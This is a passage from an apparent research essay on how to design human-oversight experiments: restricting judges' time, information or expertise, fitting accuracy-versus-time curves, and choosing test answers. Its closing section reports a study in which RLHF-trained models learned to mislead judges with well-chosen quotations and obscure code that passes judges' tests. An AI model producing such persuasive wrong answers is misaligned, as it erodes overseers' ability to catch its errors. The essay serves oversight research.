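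An appendix to the 90-second study by Parrish and colleagues provides a partial test. For each question, they chose a wrong option that at least three of the five timed readers had picked, that most untimed readers considered the best distractor, or that met both conditions. New judges who had only the story were right 70.2% of the time when the wrong option met only the timed condition, and 62.5% of the time when it met only the untimed one. This is the reverse of what one would expect if options that fooled hurried readers also fooled other hurried readers. The order was the same when judges also had quotations, or quotations and arguments.

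Luck in the original votes could erase an expected difference, but it can't easily reverse one. Parrish and colleagues had no compelling explanation for the reversal, though they suggest that a longer limit and fewer options may have made searching easier. The result concerns wrong options rather than whole questions, and the differences are modest. Still, it is a reason not to treat failure by most hurried readers as a stable property of a question. To measure how much a time limit reduces accuracy, an experimenter should sample questions without regard to timed failure, or at least select them with one group of readers and measure accuracy with another.

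### Hiding information

A judge who never sees the story, as in the debates of Michael and colleagues, can look for contradictions, ask questions and notice when one side avoids a point, but can't recover a missing fact by thinking longer. Khan and colleagues reviewed the mistakes of judges who had heard from a single advocate, and attributed 74% of these mistakes partly to the judge's failure to extract the key evidence from an advocate for the wrong answer. The judge can't tell an honest advocate who has no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who is hiding it.

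A judge who cannot see the source is in much the same position as an auditor who sees only the documents a company hands over, or a person who supervises an AI agent from the agent's own summary of its work. Khan and colleagues give a practical reason for this design, which is that a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer the question alone. Hiding the source forces the judge to rely on the method the experimenter wants to test.

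The restriction works only if the judge can't already know the answer. Both teams therefore used old science fiction stories, because few judges would have read them and general knowledge is little help in answering questions about them. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Khan and colleagues gave participants only the questions and two possible answers to each, with no story and no arguments. Participants chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The test covered only 24 questions, so some of the difference may come from which questions were included, but it shows why an experimenter should measure this baseline instead of assuming it.

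Information also leaks during the experiment. Michael and colleagues used stories averaging 27,700 characters and let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn, so two debaters could reveal up to 1.8% of a story per round. The debaters' speed could also hint at the right answer, because those arguing for the wrong one often took longer to write. Michael and colleagues therefore showed the judge neither speech until both were ready.

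These precautions use up material quickly. A judge can answer only one of a story's 20 questions, because after seeing part of the story, the others are no longer a clean test. Khan and colleagues ended up with 200 usable questions for human judges. The experimenter also has to find someone who knows the source and will argue about it. Michael and colleagues needed 19 people, 12 of them from a university debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges over about six months. Khan and colleagues avoided this need by using language models as debaters, but their human judges still spent more than a thousand hours on the task.

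### Recruiting judges without expertise

Judges without expertise can read everything and take as long as they like, but they can't tell which step in an argument is wrong or which of two confident explanations a specialist would reject. They resemble the people in Cotra's examples who supervise programs without being able to code.

GPQA, a set of questions published in 2023, provides the clearest evidence that more time doesn't make up for a judge's lack of expertise. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, and Khan and colleagues describe the answers as hard to find on the internet. Skilled people from outside the relevant field spent more than half an hour on each question, with free access to the web, and still fell well short of the specialists. That is enough time for a reader of a QuALITY story to catch up with the experts, but catching up on a GPQA question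 might take years of study.

This makes limiting the judge's expertise the most realistic way to study how people might oversee systems that know more than they do, but it also takes the most work. At half an hour each, 100 verdicts take 50 hours, compared with about two hours under QuALITY's 45-second limit, including the time to read the questions. Specialists must also write and check the answers, and mistakes in the answer key are harder to spot when only a few people understand the question.

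The main problem with using judges who lack expertise is that people without training in a field may still know some of the answers, and they differ greatly in how many. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 116 participants and questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Sixteen participants reported professional experience in medicine and ten in law. Lojban is a good choice of subject because almost nobody knows it, and only three participants said they had ever learned any constructed language.

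Limiting a judge's time, information or expertise doesn't make the judge worse at reasoning. The people who failed on GPQA questions may have been just as clever as the people who wrote them. If a future AI system follows arguments that no human can follow, an experiment with chemists and non-chemists will only loosely represent that gap. Experimenters can vary reasoning ability more directly by using weaker and stronger AI models as judges, but this replaces the human judges.

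### An experiment that used two restrictions

Bowman and colleagues used a time limit for one task and a lack of expertise for another. They hired two groups of five people through a data-labelling company. One group answered QuALITY questions under the five-minute limit. The other answered questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. This group had no time limit but could not use the web.

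Each participant answered 100 questions with the AI assistant and then a different 100 without it. On QuALITY, the assistant had the full story, and the participants could open it too. On MMLU, the participants had only their own knowledge and whatever the assistant told them. They could reset the conversation at any time to ask the same question again and see whether the answer changed. After each question, they learned the correct answer.

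| Accuracy | MMLU (no time limit) | QuALITY (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

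The weighted votes combine the answers of everyone in a group and give more weight to confident ones. Bowman and colleagues report a 36-point improvement on QuALITY by comparing two such votes, which scored 50% and 86%. The average individual improved by 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU. A vote of four people takes about four times as much human time per verdict.

On QuALITY, participants asked the assistant for quotations and searched the story to confirm them. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term that they could search for. On MMLU there was nothing to look up, so participants asked for definitions and separate facts, or put each option to the assistant as a true-or-false question, and looked for inconsistencies. Unlike a time-limited judge, who can check an answer against the evidence, a judge without expertise can often check it only against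 other statements from the same source.

The confidence ratings fit this difference. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between people's stated confidence and their accuracy. With the assistant, it fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, more than the gain in accuracy justified. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they had few ways to check them.

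These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out the best unaided performer in each group. One scored 84% on MMLU and seemed unusually good at trivia, and the other scored 89% on QuALITY and seemed unusually good at speed-reading. The design requires judges weaker than the model, and these two were not. Including them would raise the average for people alone from 57.2% to 62.6% on MMLU and from 48.6% to 56.7% on QuALITY. The higher MMLU average is only three points below the assistant's best score. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help.

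The two exceptional participants also show that a restriction does not weaken everyone equally. The five-minute limit severely restricted four of the readers but hardly affected the fifth. An experimenter should therefore test each judge's unaided accuracy under the restriction, and decide before the main experiment what to do about judges who score too well.

The tasks used different people, questions and sources of evidence, so the table's columns should not be read as a comparison between time and expertise. The participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which overseers of a more capable system could not do. But this feedback seems to have taught them little, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

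### Did the judges check the assistant or defer to it?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found a pattern that casts doubt on how much oversight took place. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages for questions they got right and 5.60 for those they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of a correct answer. The extended version of the paper gives figures for a replication with a stronger model, in which the averages were 3.61 and 5.80 and the odds fell by 15% per message.

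Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them. If cross-examining the assistant had exposed its errors, one might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often. But conversation length cannot prove that participants simply accepted the assistant's answers. People probably talk for longer about harder questions, so long conversations could go with wrong answers even if talking helped.

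A rough calculation shows that the strategy could have produced the results. Let *k* be the share of questions that a participant knows and *m* the assistant's accuracy on the rest. If the participant always defers when they don't know, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

and the participant's gain over the assistant alone is *k*(1 − *m*), provided that the assistant is equally accurate on the questions the participant knows.

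Unaided participants scored 57.2% on MMLU. If they knew the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.572, so *k* is about 43%. The assistant also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers on the rest, they would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% they scored with the assistant. Using the assistant's 65.6% accuracy with the best prompt, the predicted score would be 80%.

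The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that participants recognise what they know, and that the assistant does no worse on the questions people find difficult. If the same questions are hard for both, the prediction is too high, and participants must have caught some errors to reach 75%. But the headline result alone doesn't show that they caught any.

Recchia and colleagues contrast this with QuALITY, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy in both the original study and the replication. They argue that the strategy would have been useless there because nobody could know the answers to questions about an unread story. That seems too strong, because participants without the assistant got 48.6% right in five minutes, so they must have been finding some answers. The same calculation gives *k* of about 31% and a predicted accuracy of 72% to 77%, depending on how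 well the assistant is assumed to perform. The observed 76.8% is at the top of that range. Participants' search for quotations suggests that they may have done some real checking on QuALITY, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

The strategy is a problem for oversight because its benefit shrinks as the assistant improves. For someone who knows 43% of the answers, it adds about 18 percentage points to the assistant's accuracy when the assistant is right 57% of the time, four points when it is right 90% of the time, and less than half a point at 99%. The person catches none of the assistant's errors on questions they don't know the answer to. Recchia and colleagues' experiments used questions that few participants could answer unaided, and the simple forms of help they tested gave no overall advantage.

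To separate a judge's prior knowledge from their checking, an experimenter can ask for a provisional verdict before the judge sees any help. It is then useful to measure how often judges reject the system's wrong answers on questions where they initially had no idea. Bowman and colleagues could not calculate this rate because their participants answered different questions with and without the assistant.

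### Matching the restriction to the question

| Research question | Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many more errors do judges catch with more time? | Time | Judges can turn extra minutes into evidence |
| Can a judge reach the truth when another party holds all the evidence? | Information | Judges cannot get round the method by reading the source |
| Can people supervise work in a field they have not studied? | Expertise | Longer access to the material does not supply the missing training |
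| Does a method help by saving reading time or by supplying evidence? | Time and information, crossed | Comparing the groups separates the two effects |
| Do hurried people make the same mistakes as untrained ones? | Time and expertise, crossed | Both groups judge the same answers |

An experimenter crosses two restrictions by applying every combination of them to the same questions. None of the studies described here crosses time and information. Parrish and colleagues came closest in the pilot for their 90-second study, where they varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds and whether judges saw quotations and arguments. However, they changed the limit from one batch of questions to the next, so a difference in results between limits could be due to the questions. They also let every judge open the story, so they varied how easily judges could find the evidence but never withheld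 it.

The pilot for the five-minute study by Parrish and colleagues withheld the story at first. The 32 judges answered with no time limit, using only quotations or quotations with arguments, then opened the story for up to five minutes and answered again. Among the better half of the judges, the median time was 73 seconds for the first answer and 117 seconds for the answer with the story. Parrish and colleagues used these times to set the limit for the main experiment and did not compare accuracy before and after the judges opened the story.

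Fully crossing time with access to the story would require four groups of judges. Two groups would see only quotations from the story, and two would also see the story itself. Within each pair, one group would have a minute per question and the other 20 minutes. With 100 questions and five judges per question in each group, the experiment would produce 2,000 verdicts and take at most 350 hours of judging. If the extra 19 minutes helped only the judges who could open the story, the benefit of time would come from reading. If they helped those with only quotations nearly as much, most of the benefit would come from thinking about evidence they already had.

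## Setting the time limit and measuring accuracy against time

An experiment with limits of one minute and 20 minutes measures accuracy at only two points. Suppose judges who can open the story are right 70% of the time with the short limit and 90% with the long one. The extra 19 minutes helped, but most of the improvement could have come in the third minute or in the fifteenth. If it came in the third, a 20-minute check wastes most of the judge's time. To find out when accuracy improved, the experimenter has to measure it at several points in time and draw a curve through the results.

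### Why judges should not choose their own time

People spend longer on questions they find hard. If judges can take as long as they like, comparing their quick verdicts with their slow ones is therefore not enough to measure how time affects accuracy.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Judges spend 40 seconds on each easy question and get 90% of them right. They spend 100 seconds on each hard question and get 60% right, but would get only 50% right if they stopped at 40 seconds. The extra minute raises their accuracy on hard questions by 10 points, but a graph of accuracy against time would show that slow verdicts were 30 points less accurate than quick ones.

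*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2025) examined image labels from more than 2,500 online workers who had no time limit. Of these workers, 2,425 took longer on average over the images they got wrong, and 118 took longer over the ones they got right. These results don't show that looking at an image for longer makes people worse at recognising it.

*Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy* reports both patterns in one experiment. People compared contrasts less accurately when they were under pressure to answer quickly, as expected if more time helps. But among answers that took longer than about 0.6 seconds, slower answers were less accurate, with or without time pressure.

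Differences between people can distort the graph in the other direction. A careful judge may take longer than a careless one and be more accurate, but might still be more accurate if both had the same time. The two distortions can cancel out, so even a flat graph doesn't show that extra time doesn't help. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that workers who spent longer did better on some items, worse on others and about the same on the rest.

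Experimenters should assign time limits at random. Each question should appear under every limit, with a different judge each time, and each judge should work under every limit. This spreads hard questions and careful judges evenly across the limits.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) shows how to compare time limits. Forty-eight people judged whether news articles were relevant to topics such as black bear attacks. Each person judged 20 articles on each of six topics, with a different combination of time limit (15, 30 or 60 seconds) and text (full article or excerpt) for each topic. Rahbariasl ordered the six combinations using a Latin square, a grid in which each combination appears once in every row and column, so that none always came first, when people were new to the task, or last, when they were tired.

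### The response-deadline method

Psychologists have studied the relation between speed and accuracy for more than a century. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first such result for choices to 1911, when a researcher asked people which of two lines was longer. In the response-deadline method, participants do the same task under several time limits and learn when an answer has come too late. Accuracy typically stays at chance for a moment, rises quickly and then levels off. Researchers often describe this with the curve

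d′(*t*) = λ(1 − e^(−β(*t* − δ))) for *t* > δ

where d′ is the judge's sensitivity after time *t*. Before time δ, sensitivity is zero because the judge has not yet found anything useful. The parameter λ is the sensitivity that the judge would approach with unlimited time. The rate β determines how quickly the judge gets there: every 0.69/β seconds, half of the remaining distance to λ disappears.

A judge with λ = 2, β = 1/60 per second and δ = 20 seconds has had 40 seconds of useful time at the 60-second mark, so d′ is 2(1 − e^(−40/60)), or about 0.97. If the judge has to accept or reject a single answer and leans neither way, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), or about 69%. Φ is the inverse of the function z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. The gap between d′ and its limit of 2 halves every 42 seconds, and accuracy can never exceed 84%.

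The table compares this judge with one who must read two arguments before deciding. Reading delays the second judge's start to δ = 50 seconds, but the arguments raise λ to 2.6.

| Time | d′, story only | Accuracy, story only | Accuracy, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.31 | 56% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 0.97 | 69% | 58% |
| 90 seconds | 1.38 | 75% | 74% |
| 120 seconds | 1.62 | 79% | 81% |
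| 180 seconds | 1.86 | 82% | 88% |
| 300 seconds | 1.98 | 84% | 90% |

An experiment with a one-minute limit would show that the arguments reduce accuracy, and one with a five-minute limit would show that they improve it. One with a 90-second limit would probably show no difference. Each result would be correct for its own limit, but none would show how the two methods compare at other limits.

In a study that Heitz cites, Heitz and Engle compared people with high and low working memory on a task that required ignoring distracting letters. With deadlines between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, both groups started at about chance and appeared to reach the same final accuracy, but the high-memory group's accuracy rose faster with more time. A single deadline could have shown a large difference between the groups or none, depending on its length.

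Accuracy also depends on whether the judge assesses one answer or compares two. A judge who compares a right answer with a wrong one has two sources of evidence and, under the standard model, is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). In a two-answer test, the story-only judge in the table would score 75% at 60 seconds and 87% at 120 seconds, instead of 69% and 79%. Researchers should therefore convert results from one-answer and two-answer tests to d′ before comparing them.

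Showing judges a countdown is a good idea because it lets them plan for the deadline. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain that to earn the most, people should decide on less and less evidence as a deadline approaches, and should start doing so earlier if they are unsure how much time is left.

The response-signal method prevents this planning. Participants must answer when a signal appears, and they can't predict when that will be. In a story-reading test, the text might vanish without warning after 30, 60, 120 or 240 seconds. Heitz describes a comparison of the two methods, using the same people and task, in which the curves agreed surprisingly well, although accuracy was somewhat lower with signals. A known deadline is usually better for oversight research, because a reviewer with 15 cases to check in an hour knows that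 each can have about four minutes. The signal method is more useful for measuring how quickly evidence accumulates.

Most of the work behind this curve concerns decisions that take about a second, and it may not fit people who search a story for minutes. Even a good fit would not show that they build up evidence gradually. Suppose that on a share *k* of two-answer questions, a judge has a constant chance per second of finding a decisive sentence, and otherwise guesses. Average accuracy would be

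½ + ½*k*(1 − e^(−β(*t* − δ)))

which has the same shape, although each individual judge goes from knowing nothing to knowing the answer in one step. For estimating what another minute is worth, this doesn't matter much. It would matter to anyone trying to speed the judges up, because better search tools would help with finding a sentence but not necessarily with weighing evidence.

### Does checking ever stop helping?

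Some recent theory assumes a different curve. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model AI systems that generate possible discoveries, check them, and train on the ones that pass. In one part of the analysis, the false-accept rate falls as a power of the effort *w* spent on each check:

*f*(*w*) = *f*₀(*w*/*w*₀)^(−*k*)

Here *f*₀ is the false-accept rate at a reference effort *w*₀, and a larger *k* means errors fall faster. Avestimehr and colleagues measure effort in computation and call the formula "stylized", so they are not claiming it describes people.

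Over a short range, a power law and an exponential curve can be almost identical. The story-only judge in the table accepts 31% of wrong answers at 60 seconds and 21% at 120. A power law through those two points has *k* of about 0.59. At 90 seconds, it predicts a false-accept rate of 24.7% and the exponential curve predicts 24.5%, a difference no realistic experiment could detect.

With more time, the predictions diverge. After eight minutes, the power law predicts that the judge accepts 9% of wrong answers, and the exponential curve predicts 16%. After an hour, the power law predicts 3%, and the exponential curve still predicts 16%. The power law fails for checks shorter than about eight seconds, where it predicts that the judge accepts more than 100% of wrong answers.

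The shape of the curve affects how reliable an overseer can be. Avestimehr and colleagues show that as genuine discoveries become rarer, the system must make fewer false accepts to ensure that most of what it keeps is sound. Under the power law, a judge can always meet a stricter target by checking for longer. In the example, a false-accept rate of 10% takes seven minutes per answer, and 1% takes about six hours. Under the exponential curve, the judge can't reach even 10% without also rejecting more right answers, however long the check lasts. To tell which curve describes a group of judges, an experimenter needs at least one time limit far longer than the rest.

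### Ninety seconds with a story

The single-turn debate study by Parrish and colleagues had 194 workers, a 90-second limit and three conditions. Workers read the question and both answers, then started the timer, which opened the story. In the first condition, they saw only the story. In the second, quotations supporting each answer appeared beside the story, and clicking a quotation took the worker to its place in the text. In the third, workers also saw a written argument for each answer.

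All this material disappeared for the 30-second grace period. Parrish and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it was still missing when that period ended. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and no worker saw the same question in two conditions. Workers rotated through the conditions over three rounds in a random, balanced order.

Parrish and colleagues gave accuracy separately for each of their ways of picking the wrong option.

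| | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, option fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy, option chosen by full readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Accuracy, both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Median time used | 69 seconds | 54 seconds | 57 seconds |

About half the questions met both criteria, so overall accuracy was roughly 65% to 69% with the story alone, 73% to 74% with quotations, and 70% to 71% with quotations and arguments. The quotations added roughly five to eight points, and the median worker finished 15 seconds sooner.

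Extra time had much less effect. In the pilot, a separate group of 55 workers judged the arguments as the writers produced them. The first round had a 60-second limit, which several workers who had arguments to read complained was too short, so Parrish and colleagues raised it to 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round. In the third round, half the questions had a limit of 90 seconds and half had 120. Accuracy barely changed, and it was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Where longer limits did improve accuracy, the gains were largest when workers had only the story.

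Besides their limits and questions, the rounds differed in how much experience the participants had. Workers in the main study improved by about four points with practice, so practice in the pilot should have made the longer limits look better. However, the writers learned after each round which of their arguments had persuaded judges, and may have become better at defending wrong answers. The pilot rules out a large benefit from the extra minute, but not a modest one.

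In the main study, workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. But this compares different people, some of whom were better at the task. Workers who did well in one condition also tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. We therefore can't use this comparison to infer how a slow worker would have done in less time.

### Why an extra minute made so little difference

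One possible explanation is that the limit did not constrain most workers. Every median time was at least 20 seconds below the limit, so at least half the verdicts came from people who could have continued. If people stop when they feel ready, they would not use the extra time from raising the limit from 90 seconds to 120.

But a limit can hurry people even when they finish well before it. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. With a deadline of 1.4 seconds, they typically answered in 0.7 seconds and almost never missed it. Their accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 86.8% when they had no deadline. Without the deadline, nearly 39% of answers took longer than 1.4 seconds. The penalty for missing the deadline was ten times the penalty for a wrong answer, so they had a stronger reason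 to hurry than the story readers, who had a 30-second grace period.

Showing whether a limit constrains judges therefore requires knowing how long they would take without it, as well as how many run out of time. The pilot for the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues gives some idea. Its better judges spent a median of 117 seconds with the story, although they had already studied the quotations, and a quarter of their verdicts took more than 195 seconds. The pilot judges were different people, hired as freelancers, but their times suggest that 90 seconds cut some judges' work short.

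Another explanation is that all three pilot limits were far too short for reading. At a normal reading speed, a judge would read only 3% to 7% of a 5,000-word story in one minute and 7% to 13% in two. Parrish and colleagues doubted this explanation because they would have expected the effect of extra time to vary more between workers. This objection is not strong, since someone who reads twice as fast as the others would still miss most of the story in two minutes.

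More time must help eventually, since Pang and colleagues' untimed readers did far better than their timed ones. But a rough comparison of two studies suggests that accuracy may improve very little between the first minute and the fifth. Pang and colleagues' timed readers scored 48.2% with 45 seconds, while Bowman and colleagues' unaided participants scored only 48.6% with five minutes, or 56.7% with the speed-reader included. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and may have used questions of different difficulty.

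A third explanation is that judges had already found most of what they could by searching. A judge can look up the obvious names within a minute. If the sentences around them don't settle the question, a second minute of searching probably won't either. This would explain why quotations helped more than extra time did, and why longer limits helped most when workers had to find the evidence themselves.

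The second and third explanations are compatible, and in my view they explain the results better than the first. Judges gain accuracy early from searching and later from reading, with a flat stretch in between. An experimenter who tested only limits between 60 and 120 seconds would wrongly conclude from the flat stretch that judges can't do better. An experiment could test this by adding limits of five, ten and 20 minutes and recording whether judges are searching or reading from start to finish.

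### Where shorter limits did no harm

Researchers who build search engines have studied time limits because they need people to judge huge numbers of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and want to pay for as little time as possible. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues) reports that limiting the time improved the quality of online workers' judgments, which was highest with 25 to 30 seconds per document. *Crowdsourcing Relevance* (Maddalena) suggests that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers.

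In Rahbariasl's experiment, too, overall accuracy changed little with the time limit. It was about 70% with 15 or 30 seconds and 72% with 60, a difference that chance could explain. But the time limit did have an effect when the two kinds of error are counted separately.

| Limit | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time used | 9.0 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 17.0 seconds |
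| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Irrelevant documents accepted | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Relevant documents accepted | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| Clock ran out | 18% | 7% | 2% |

With less time, people accepted more documents of both kinds, so they made more false accepts but slightly fewer false rejects. The two changes largely cancelled out in the accuracy figure, though the rise in false accepts was far too large to be due to chance. The difference may not matter for a search engine, but accepting 30% of the wrong answers instead of 23% could be a serious loss for someone checking the work of an AI system.

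The longer limit also seemed to help more when there was more to read. As the limit increased from 15 to 60 seconds, d′ rose from 1.01 to 1.27 for full articles but only from 1.24 to 1.31 for excerpts. The single-turn pilot showed the same pattern, in which extra time helped workers without quotations the most.

Lim and colleagues tested much shorter limits. They randomly divided 30 online workers into three groups and showed each worker 250 photographs of dogs from ten breeds. Workers saw each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on their group, and could then take as long as they liked to choose a breed. Average accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds. The drop at 2.5 seconds may be chance, since each group had only ten people, or it may reflect boredom. Workers couldn't answer before the photograph disappeared, and four in the 2.5-second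 group complained about the wait.

The shortest limit affected some photographs more than others. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy was 68.8% at 0.1 seconds and 95.0% at one second. An average over all the photographs would hide much of that loss. Similarly, an average over all questions might hide a loss on questions that require a judge to connect distant parts of a story.

Accuracy on these tasks is close to the top of its curve within seconds, so a shorter limit can save time with little loss of accuracy. Near the bottom of a curve, a small change in the limit can affect accuracy. In *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity*, people made a difficult visual comparison with 53% accuracy under a 0.4-second deadline and 57.6% under a 0.6-second one. An experimenter can't use results from dog photographs to decide how much time to allow for checking a long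 argument, because they don't show where on its curve that task would be at a given limit.

### Choosing the limits

An experimenter can start with a pilot in which judges have no time limit. The most useful figures are the quartiles of the judging times, the times within which a quarter, half and three-quarters of the verdicts are complete.

Parrish and colleagues used timings from their pilot to set the five-minute limit in their two-turn study. In the pilot, the better judges gave three-quarters of their first verdicts, without the story, within 101 seconds, and three-quarters of their verdicts with the story within 195 seconds. Together these come to 296 seconds, or about five minutes. They wanted to leave enough time even for the longer or harder questions, and this was a sensible way to choose the limit.

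To measure the effect of time, an experiment needs limits that cut people off. With the same pilot times for the story, one might choose limits of 30, 60, 120, 200 and 600 seconds, where the middle three are near the first quartile (54), median (117) and third quartile (195). Heitz recommends limits that extend beyond the normal range of times in both directions, but not so far that people guess or never notice the limit. Estimating λ, β and δ requires at least three limits, but with only three, the curve can pass through every point even if it has the wrong shape. Many experiments use five to eight.

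The pilot shows when judges choose to stop, which may be long before they have learned all they could from the material. So at least a few verdicts should come from people who have done the whole task, which for a story means reading all of it.

Widely spaced limits are best because differences in accuracy between them take fewer verdicts to detect. Suppose the story-only curve from the example is correct and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 60 seconds from 120 would take about 270 verdicts at each limit, while distinguishing 90 seconds from 120 would take about 2,000. Both figures assume independent verdicts, so the real numbers would be higher when the same judges and questions appear many times.

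Collecting 300 verdicts at each of the five limits above would take at most 84 hours of judging. A further 300 verdicts at 30 minutes each could add 150 hours, so the experimenter might collect fewer of those and accept a less precise estimate of the top of the curve.

Judges should be free to answer early, as Lim and colleagues recommend, and the experimenter should record the time they use. In Rahbariasl's study, people given four times as long spent less than twice as much time. A graph of accuracy against the limit would therefore overstate how much extra time the improvement took. Plotting accuracy under each limit against the average time used solves this without bringing back the problem of self-chosen time, provided the limit for each verdict was assigned at random.

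For each limit, the experimenter should also report how often judges ran out of time and how those cases were scored. Rahbariasl hid the document when time was up but still let people answer, whereas other experimenters count a late answer as wrong. If judges run out of time on 10% of verdicts in a two-answer test, counting those verdicts as wrong gives an accuracy about five points lower than letting the judges guess. In the example, that difference is larger than the gain from checking for 120 seconds instead of 90.

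## Choosing the answers that judges will check

Even a carefully measured curve of accuracy against time holds only for answers like those the judges checked. Two wrong answers to the same question can take very different amounts of work to expose. One might contradict itself in its second sentence, while the other relies on a real quotation that means something different in context. If the wrong answers in a test were mostly self-contradictory, three minutes would seem like plenty of time to check an answer, even if judges needed longer to catch a misleading quotation.

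Training can change which errors a model makes. If people reward it for answers they approve of, it may become right more often, or its errors may become harder to notice. An error rate measured on the model's old answers could then be badly wrong for its new ones.

### Answers trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each of the two tasks had 250 questions. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question. They saw a QuALITY passage, a question with two options, and a model's argument for one of the options. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program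 solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. No judge saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes for human approval. For reading, they tried two reward models, which score answers. One imitated people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded passing each problem's two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program. Judges' verdicts correlated with this reward at 0.59, with each other at 0.63, and with true correctness at only 0.49.

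| | Reading, QuALITY ratings | Reading, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accepts before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False accepts after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All errors before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All errors after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in overall approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

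The training barely changed how often the answers were right. After training with the QuALITY reward, judges were wrong more than half the time.

Reduced effort by the judges doesn't explain the result. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

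The judges' comments help explain what went wrong. One question asked whether the Belphins, who rule Earth in one of the stories, are robots or aliens. They are robots, but both versions of the model argued for aliens. The starting model quoted a passage that had little to do with the question, and a judge noticed. The trained model chose its quotations better, and a judge wrote that it had provided the evidence needed. In one programming problem, the starting model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its judge tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, yet passed every test its judge wrote. It was also harder to read, with tangled loops and no separate functions, so the judge had to rely on tests.

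Wen and colleagues also trained models using the true answers as the reward, and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. The models were right more often, and false accepts rose much less than after training on approval. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than further training itself, caused most of the harm.

### Comparing judges on the same errors

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-accept rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, because training can change the overall rate just by changing which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose the starting model gets 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones wrong, and judges accept 20% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of those to hard ones. If training corrects all the easy ones and changes nothing else, the false-accept rate across all wrong answers rises from 40% to 60%, although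 no answer has become more persuasive.

Using shared errors removes this problem. On the reading task, which had only two options, it also ensures that both versions chose the same wrong option and differed only in their arguments. On the programming task, the two programs could contain different bugs, so the rise in false accepts may partly reflect bugs that were harder to find.

However, the rates leave out errors that training introduced, and they rest on a modest sample. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both versions got right or both got wrong, about half of each, so there were roughly 100 shared errors. If one judge checked each answer, the 24-point rise would have a standard error of about seven points. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

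### Would more time have helped?

Wen and colleagues used one time limit for each task, so their results cannot show whether judges would have caught the persuasive errors with more time. The false-accept rate at three minutes could be the same either way.

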